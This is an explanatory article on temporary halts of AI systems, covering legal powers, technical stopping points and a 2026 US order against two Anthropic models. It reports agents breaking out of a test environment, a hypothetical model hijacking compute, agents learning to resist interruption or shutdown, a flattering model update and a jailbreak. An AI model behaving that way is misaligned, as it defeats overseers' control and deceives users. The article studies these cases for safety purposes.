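# Temporary Halts on Particular AI Systems and Actions

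## What a temporary halt is and what its parts are

On January 11, 2026, Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, because X had no effective safeguards against illegal sexual content, as The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reported. The regulator lifted the restriction twelve days later, after X added safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*.

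A temporary halt is a measure that stops a particular AI system, or one thing the system does, for a time and leaves open whether that system or activity may resume. It is a suspension when a public authority or a court orders it, and a pause when a developer imposes it on itself, alone or with other developers.

A permanent ban also stops a system, but makes no provision for resuming it. The distinction between a temporary halt and a permanent ban can be unclear. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to interrupt machines, describes a 2024 American order that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, so the company cannot resume the old system when the prohibition expires.

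A recall takes back or repairs a product, sometimes without stopping its use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a recall can include disabling a system that is already in use. But when the American road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023, the cars received a software update over the air and stayed on the road. A fine takes money from a company and leaves the system running, though the threat of a fine may make the company obey a halt. A company that ignores a European Commission demand to withdraw a general-purpose model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A general pause stops a whole class of AI development across many developers, so unlike a halt on one chatbot, it depends on rivals trusting one another.

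Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding rules on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when a stopped system may start again.

### What there is to stop

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on its weights, which are the numbers inside it. During training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether inside a company or with the public.

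A halt can apply to either stage. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them briefly reached the internet from a test environment. It resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked during training.

The location of a model's weights affects a halt more than almost anything else about the model. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But when a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, the developer can end access by refusing those requests. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) limited *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for responding to dangerous models after release, to models kept this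 way. They considered restrictions on access largely unenforceable for models whose weights anyone can download.

An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a task of many steps with little human involvement, because it has tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the account's password sends the email. Whoever runs that program can therefore stop the emails by revoking the password, whatever the model produces. "System" means the model, program and accounts together, and a halt on one of them may leave the others running.

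### The seven parts

Suppose a bank runs an agent that answers customers' questions and pays their bills. The agent starts paying forged invoices, and the country's banking supervisor orders a temporary halt. This halt, like any other, has seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Which person or body may order the halt | The banking supervisor orders it. |
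| Trigger | The finding or event that permits or requires it | The agent paid forty forged invoices in one week. |
| Scope | What stops, for whom and where | The agent may not pay anyone new; it still answers questions. |
| Speed | How soon the stop must take effect | The bank has two hours, and payments under way may finish. |
| Length | How long the halt lasts if nobody does anything | The order lapses after thirty days unless the supervisor renews it. |
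| Review | Who can re-examine the halt, and when | The bank may take the order to a tribunal within five days. |
| Restart condition | What someone must show or do before the halt ends | An outside laboratory sends the agent 500 forged invoices and it pays none. |

The first part determines how many steps must come before a halt. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to do it. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable.

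In practice, private organizations often make the decision. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents in which an AI system was central to some harm, and found a stop of any kind, temporary or final, in only 241. Companies and other private bodies withdrew their own systems in 76 of those cases, agencies or governments ordered the stop in 58, and courts ordered it in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and an automatic mechanism inside the system stopped it in 32. These proportions are rough, because the two language models that did the first round of coding agreed on what had stopped the system only about 80 percent of the time, and harms that someone quietly prevented are less likely to be in the database.

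A trigger can be an event, such as a crash, or a judgment reached over several exchanges. The Malaysian regulator sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8. X replied on January 7 and 9, relying mainly on tools for users to report images, and the regulator decided that this did not address risks in the design of Grok itself. Developers' own promises can fail to specify a trigger, so that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has broken them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one commitment to "pause development when necessary" and faults it for not specifying what would trigger the pause.

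A halt can cover all of a model or only part of its use. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction: limits on particular users, on how often anyone may use the model, on single features, and on types of use, and, at the most extreme, a shutdown of the whole model. They describe a scenario in which a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, and people then use the model to run agents that destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, so only use above that limit stops. It then tracks down the culprits and lifts the limit some months later.

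A halt's actual scope can also differ from its written scope. Rozenshtein recounts how a US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so the models went offline for everyone.

An urgent halt does not have to be abrupt, since stopping abruptly can itself do damage. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a set of linked payments could also do damage.

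The aviation order also shows how a halt can end. The FAA acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for the fleet's return. It eventually required every aircraft to complete a list of corrections before flying again, and it lifted the grounding in November 2020 on that basis. Perez points out that the return did not depend on finishing the accident investigation. Proving that the danger has gone is different from fully explaining how it arose, and a restart condition that requires the full explanation may keep a repaired system switched off for a long time.

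Most agency orders take effect immediately, without a judge's approval. A court reviews an order afterwards if the affected company brings a case.

### Narrow, temporary, revisable

A halt is narrow when it covers only one function, one group of users or one place. The least restrictive measure is the narrowest halt that still removes the danger, and it depends on which functions, users or places the operator can separate. The Malaysian restriction covered only one country, but it was wide in function because it cut off the whole chatbot, not just its image generation.

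In the loose sense, a halt is temporary if the system may come back. In the strict sense, it is temporary only if it has an expiry date or the authority has a duty to renew it. Without an expiry date, a halt continues if nobody acts. Malaysia's regulator called its measure temporary, but its statement, as reported by Bernama, the national news agency, kept the restriction in place "until effective safeguards are implemented". The statement gave no end date and no way to measure "effective". The restriction ended after twelve days because the regulator met with X and was satisfied. Nothing in the published terms would have ended it if the talks had stalled.

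A halt is revisable when someone has the power to lift it early, narrow it, widen it or bring it back as the facts change. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, report that the two countries were the first to block Grok. Indonesia later let the service resume while officials continued to verify X's new measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Continued checking gives an authority facts it might use to revise its decision again.

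These properties come apart. Ireland's data protection regulator asked X to stop training AI models on one category of personal data, the kind that an agent called Grok Bot picks up about people other than its user, for instance a friend in a holiday photo. X agreed. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* gives no end date for the arrangement, which is about as narrow as a halt can be and, in the strict sense, not temporary. (It also sits between a suspension and a pause, because the regulator made a request and the company complied.)

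The reverse happened in 2010, when the US Department of the Interior stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out. That halt had an end date but was not narrow. A federal court criticized it as a "blanket moratorium" that treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The grounding of the 737 MAX was not narrow and had no end date, but the FAA could revise it and did. A halt would be temporary but not revisable if a law switched off a service for exactly ninety days and gave nobody the power to shorten the period when engineers fixed the fault in the first week.

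An expiry date and a power of revision are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The date protects a company against an authority that forgets or delays, but it doesn't protect the public if the thirty days run out while the agent is still paying forged invoices. The banking supervisor in the invented case can therefore renew the halt.

### Two meanings of "suspensory"

Lawyers use "suspensory" and related words for two things with opposite effects. A suspensory order stops an act temporarily without finally deciding whether the act is lawful or safe. The banking supervisor's order is suspensory because it stops the agent's payments while the supervisor finds out what went wrong. If the bank challenges the order before the tribunal and the law gives the challenge suspensive effect, the order stops applying until the tribunal has ruled, and the agent resumes paying bills that afternoon.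 If the law does not give the challenge that effect, the payments stay off during the dispute. If the tribunal then takes six weeks, the thirty-day order may expire before anyone has decided whether it was justified.

So the same word can describe a rule that keeps an AI system stopped and a rule that sets it running again. With suspensive effect, the bank's customers bear the risk during the wait, because the agent is running and may still be faulty, whereas without it the bank bears the risk, because the agent stays stopped and the supervisor may have been wrong.

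Suspensive effect in this sense begins automatically when the challenge is filed. A court can also reach the same result by its own decision, as happened with the drilling moratorium. The moratorium suspended drilling, drilling companies sued, and the court ordered the government not to enforce the moratorium. The Department of the Interior withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and the court held the department in contempt. An appeals court reversed that finding because, as Perez explains, the first ruling had barred the government only from enforcing the moratorium it named, so the government could still order a new one.

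## How a halt is carried out in a running AI service

A regulator or court describes what must stop, and the people who run the service must then find where in the system they can stop it. In the invented case of the bank, a model on the developer's servers sends a payment request and a program at the bank makes the payment. The bank can refuse that one payment, revoke the program's access to the payment system, or drop its connection to the model. The developer can replace the model or switch it off for every customer.

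### From one action to a training run

The times given here are rough, and they assume that the operator built the switch in advance.

| Stopping point | Who controls it | How fast it works | What keeps running | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action of an agent | Whoever runs the agent's program | Seconds or less | The rest of the task | One step, such as a payment |
| A tool | Whoever issued the password or key | Minutes | The agent, without that tool | Every task that needs the tool |
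| A feature | The developer, or the business that built the app | Minutes to hours | The rest of the service | One function, such as making images |
| An account or user group | The developer or the business | Minutes, if it can identify the users | The service for everyone else | All access, for those it excludes |
| A region | The developer, or local network operators | Hours | The service elsewhere | All access from that place |
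| A model version | The developer | Hours to a day or so | An earlier version | Whatever the newer version did better |
| All access to a model | The developer or its cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The developer's other models | The model, and any program that works only with it |
| A training run | The developer | Minutes | Every model already in use | Nothing at once; later models arrive later |

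Stopping a single action requires a program that watches the agent. *AIR* (2026) describes one that checks each step after the agent completes it. If the step has caused an incident, the agent follows prepared instructions to end the harm and restore a safe state, then derives a rule that blocks similar plans in later tasks. Because the check comes after the step, the bank would already have paid the first forged invoice. Some harms require a check beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a filter that automatically blocks instructions for designing a new pathogen, since nobody can take them back once a user has them.

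Removing a tool from an agent usually means revoking a password or key, and an outside service can do this without knowing who runs the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Willison's (2026) account of a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke a set of its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. This was how OpenAI found out that the attacker was its own system.

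A developer can block web browsing, filter the model's answers, or shorten the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. These restrictions can have side effects. For instance, a shorter context window breaks any application that sends the model longer documents. The developer can also train the model further to avoid dangerous answers, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that this may steer the model away from using an ability without removing it.

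To halt access for one group of users, a developer must be able to identify them. Paying customers are easy to identify, but it is much harder to identify people who use the model through another company's app. If the developer can't tell which users are dangerous, it can cut off everyone except customers it has approved. A regional block relies on the apparent location of each connection, which users can disguise by routing their traffic through another country. The block also can't separate users by citizenship, which was the obstacle Anthropic faced under the US order of June 2026.

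That order gives some idea of how quickly a developer can end all access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Its suspension notice went up about three and a half hours later, at 00:50 UTC, according to IsDown (2026), a website that tracks outages. The company's other models kept running. Claude Marketplaces, a website for users of Anthropic's models, reported that new chat sessions switched to another model, while requests that outside programs sent to Fable 5 by name returned errors. Businesses using those programs therefore got no answers until someone changed the software.

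Halting a training run has, in one sense, the broadest effect of any halt because it affects every later use of the model, yet users may not notice it. A developer that regularly saves the weights during training can resume from the last saved copy, so a pause such as OpenAI's in September 2026 need not destroy the work already done.

### Withdrawing an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt,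 the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began returning all users to the previous version.

The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported on April 29 that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day. Changing the prompt was faster because it left the model's weights alone, and OpenAI says this change removed much, but not all, of the harm. ChatGPT stayed available during both the prompt change and the rollback.

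Recognizing the problem was the slower part. Before release, OpenAI had shown the update to a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it launched the update because of the good results. Staff had no written trigger for withdrawing it.

A rollback works only if the older version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model secretly takes computing power from other copies of itself. Its developer shuts it down and does not restore any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same tendency.

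### Plans for responding to incidents

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues adapted their plan for restricting a running AI service from American government guidance on computer security incidents. The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The company makes most of the difficult choices during preparation, when it decides what will trigger a restriction, who may order one, and what customers will use while it is in force.

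In the scenario of the model that takes computing power, users begin receiving answers unrelated to their questions. When more than 3 percent of answers are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. The security team finds that something has hijacked the requests, and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, using authority the plan already grants. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault, as a reason to let some halts happen automatically. They also warn that a trigger set too low will produce false alarms, and that staff who see many false alarms stop treating them as emergencies.

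The scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate the plan without testing it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, made these restrictions one layer of a wider defense that also includes risk assessment before release. By 2026, researchers were paying more attention to agents, whose effects can persist after the model stops. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, recommends that operators revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues of pending work and preserve its records. It also recommends regular rehearsals. American proposals for emergency shutdown powers would legally require shutdown tests.

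*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) addresses the more extreme case of a system that has escaped its operators' control. Its plan first cuts off the infrastructure the system needs to run and spread. The system may still exist once contained, so a separate step removes its ability to operate freely before recovery begins.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

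### One halt from detection to restart

Suppose the bank's agent began paying forged invoices after the developer released a new version of its model. On Monday morning a clerk notices that several customers are disputing payments to unfamiliar companies. A search finds the forty forged invoices, the bank informs the supervisor, and the order to stop paying anyone new arrives at noon.

The order sets the scope of the halt, but the bank still has to choose where in the system to apply it. Disconnecting the model would also stop the agent from answering questions, which the order still allows it to do. The bank's duty officer therefore decides to remove the agent's permission to add new payees, and an engineer does so at 12:20.

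Some sessions began before then and may hold a temporary pass to the payment system that stays valid for another hour. Some payments are also already waiting in a queue. The engineer cancels the passes and freezes the queue. Staff then go through the queue by hand. They let payments already under way finish, as the order permits, and hold the rest.

Before anyone changes the model, the bank copies the evidence. *SoK* lists what investigators need: logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, the conversations, the documents the agent retrieved, and the contents of its memory. Without the documents, the bank might never learn whether the agent misread the invoices or followed an instruction hidden in them.

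The bank then asks the developer to move the bank back to the previous version of the model, which still answers customers' questions. This does not undo everything the newer version did. If the agent had saved a note describing one of the forgers as a trusted supplier, the older model would read the same note, and so might any other agent that had copied it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they work, distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored information behind it, and repairing whatever was derived from that information. The bank has to stop the payments and also find and delete the note and any copies.

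The developer produces a fix, and the bank tests it on the forty forged invoices. Passing that test proves little, because the developer may have trained the model on those invoices. The supervisor's restart condition therefore requires a test on 500 new forgeries from an outside laboratory. But an agent that refused every invoice would also meet that condition, so the laboratory should include genuine invoices too. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to check that a repair has not caused new faults.

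When the agent passes, the bank restores payments in stages. For the first week the agent may pay new suppliers for one customer in a hundred, up to €200 at a time, and a member of staff approves each payment. If no forged invoice gets through, the bank then raises the limits, while staying ready to withdraw permission. The supervisor has to narrow its order at each stage, so the order must be revisable.

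According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model it had built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

The bank's halt works partly because the agent does nothing to prevent it. An agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it might come to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that bring more.

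"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside, so the robot gets 0. Carrying boxes now yields an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting them. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the boxes brought in. Similarly, an agent that loses reward whenever someone presses its off switch may learn to disable the switch.

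Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behavior. In a situation *h*, the agent follows an imposed policy, such as standing still, with probability θ·*I*(*h*), and its own policy otherwise. *I*(*h*), a number from 0 to 1, expresses how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. The cap θ starts below 1, because an agent that people always stopped at the same spot would never learn what lies beyond it. It rises toward 1 over time.

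An agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any behavior imposed during the interruption, there is some schedule for raising θ under which the policy eventually does as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent must end up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so that it has no learned reason to avoid or seek interruption.

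Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods, and only Q-learning meets this condition without modification. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, both move the estimate toward a target made from the reward just received, *r*, and the value of the next situation, *s*′:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the value of the best action available in *s*′
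- Sarsa: *r* + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes in *s*′

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When a person forces the agent to stop, Q-learning still uses the best action that was available, so the interruption does not lower its estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its estimates fall for places where people interrupt the agent.

In the paper's example of this effect, γ is 0.5, and an agent can stay in a first room and earn 0.9 at every step or go on to a second room and earn 1 at every step. Without interruptions, going on is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, while staying is worth 1.8. If people can interrupt the agent only in the second room, do so at least half the time, and the agent earns 0 when they do, going on is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first room, where it can't be interrupted, whereas Q-learning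 still learns that going on is better. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by calculating its target from an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

The proofs for both methods assume a limited number of situations, all of which the agent can reach and try endlessly. They concern what the agent eventually learns, so it may still avoid interruption before then. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether their approach extends to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without a table of values. OpenAI describes training ChatGPT's models by rating their responses and making the higher-rated ones more likely, which sounds closer to those methods. The result for Q-learning therefore gives little assurance about today's language models, and researchers have since reported that, in tests, some of these models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

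When a halt is announced in advance, say by two hours, the agent should put its work in order without trying to prevent the stop. Orseau and Armstrong thought this further problem might need a completely different solution.

### Copies and dependent services

Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal prototype involved in it. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the prototype inside the company. A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. Partner companies may also hold copies, and O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require these partners to carry out any halt. A developer would have no such control over stolen copies, or over a model that managed to copy itself to other machines.

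Cloud companies could cut off a customer who was running a dangerous copy of a model, because running a large model for many users takes a great deal of computing power, most of which is in their data centers. Investigators would first have to trace the harm to that customer, and the companies could not stop someone who ran a smaller model on their own machines.

A company can also be forced to halt its model because another model's weights have become public. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, one company's model weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks that defeat the safeguards on a competitor's model. The competitor withdraws its own model, the only one it controls, and the leaked one stays in circulation.

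Even a successful halt can harm people who rely on the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022, before many businesses could have come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to be more reluctant to withdraw a model once other services rely on it, because doing so could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. They recommend agreeing on substitutes in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to exempt safety halts from guarantees of continuous service, because a developer bound by such a guarantee may be tempted to restore a dangerous model too soon.

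Customers can also prepare for a halt. After the US order of June 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised businesses to plan for a model becoming unavailable and to consider building their systems to work with several models, though it acknowledged that this could be costly and inefficient. The same halt must not affect the backup model, so another model from the same developer may not be enough. For a few uses, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a substitute.

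## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defending their computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed many requests about computer security to an older model, Opus 4.8. Three days later the US government restricted both models, and by midnight no customer could use either.

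### From release to restart

The dispute began on Thursday, June 11, when Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told senior officials that his company's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials then spoke several times with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On Friday evening Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Amodei a letter that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

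Talks began almost at once. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday. The day before, over 80 cybersecurity specialists, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, had published an open letter urging the administration to lift the restrictions. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* said the talks went more easily because Amodei largely stayed out of them. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick instead.

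On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. The company was still negotiating with the government over which other organizations could use Mythos 5.

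### The license requirement

American export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, including software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The bureau usually changes the controls by publishing a rule, but it can also privately send one company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

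Lutnick treated the two models as technology under the export rules, and giving a foreign person access to them as an export. He required Anthropic to get a license for each such export and threatened criminal and civil penalties for acting without one.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to India under this rule. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so she could open the file freely once she had a green card. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

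Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither clearly covers the order. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export rules. It lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing service, the power applies to technology that the government has identified through a separate process, which involves several departments and a public comment period.

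Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily follow the process for license applications, which involves the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't show whether anyone had identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as section 4817 requires.

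The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives this concern a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as the order did.

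The order also conflicted with the administration's stated policy. A June 2 executive order had let developers voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The think tank R Street argued that Lutnick had imposed the mandatory licensing that the executive order ruled out, with less process than the voluntary arrangement provided.

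### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the government might be controlling the weights, the model's answers, or any use of the model.

Model weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that it might have shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

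The argument about answers starts from the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be technology, and sending it to Toronto might be an export. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is harder to apply to a recipe or a contract summary. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not mention individual answers or name the controlled items they might help someone build.

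That leaves use of the model, where the bureau's own past statements count against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, because nothing has been revealed. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau currently lacks this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt.

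The government's best reply is that enough use of a model can transfer some of its abilities, even if the weights never move. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which is nearly unreadable. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly recover source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one. The comparison is most relevant to foreigners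 inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule applies to them. For users abroad, the department would have to explain what had left the country.

The government might have used other laws, though each has difficulties. The bureau could have published a category for models above some level of ability. Mayer Brown suggests this as a next step because other developers would then know what worries the government. The Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia under sanctions law, but that law forbids controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

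The department did not publicly defend its reading, and no court ruled on it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use was an export. The opinions and the 2016 rule make the department's position hard to sustain without a new statute. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to export law's assumption that a controlled thing moves from one place to another. When a model runs on a company's servers, people abroad can use its abilities without possessing anything.

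### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, Anthropic noted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company had little information for sorting its users. R Street lists an email address, a registration form and the apparent location of the connection, none of which shows a person's citizenship. A passport check would not have been enough, because foreign passport holders with permanent residence were allowed to use the models. An American could also have asked Fable 5 a question for a foreigner and passed on the answer.

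So the order cut off Americans it did not mention, as well as people in allied countries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. Many of the cybersecurity specialists who signed the open letter defend the kinds of systems the government wanted to protect.

Anthropic could perhaps have kept some customers connected, but every wrong guess about a user's nationality would have exposed the company to criminal penalties. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials had given it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, which would have been too short to build a system for checking hundreds of millions of users. Reddie suggests in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

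The partial release of June 26 set a limit that Anthropic could apply, because it knows which organization holds an account. Lutnick attached a list of organizations to his letter and exempted them, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If Lutnick had started with the list on June 12, the organizations that defend important networks could have kept Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign researchers could have worked on the repair from the first day.

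Such a list could not have covered Fable 5's public users, so a narrower halt on Fable 5 would have had to stop the model from examining code for weaknesses while leaving everything else on. Anthropic's eventual fix did roughly this. But on June 12, officials had just learned that someone had got past the existing blocks on computer security requests, so they had some reason to doubt that another block would hold.

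### Two accounts of the bypass

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found one and used it to make Fable 5 identify software weaknesses, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what Anthropic did when officials called.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks likened what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to another official, the administration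 had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

Kessler put less weight on Amazon's warning. When a member of the House committee asked whether Jassy's warning had prompted the order, Kessler replied that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. The government has not published that evaluation. The news outlet Semafor reported that some officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this with the company.

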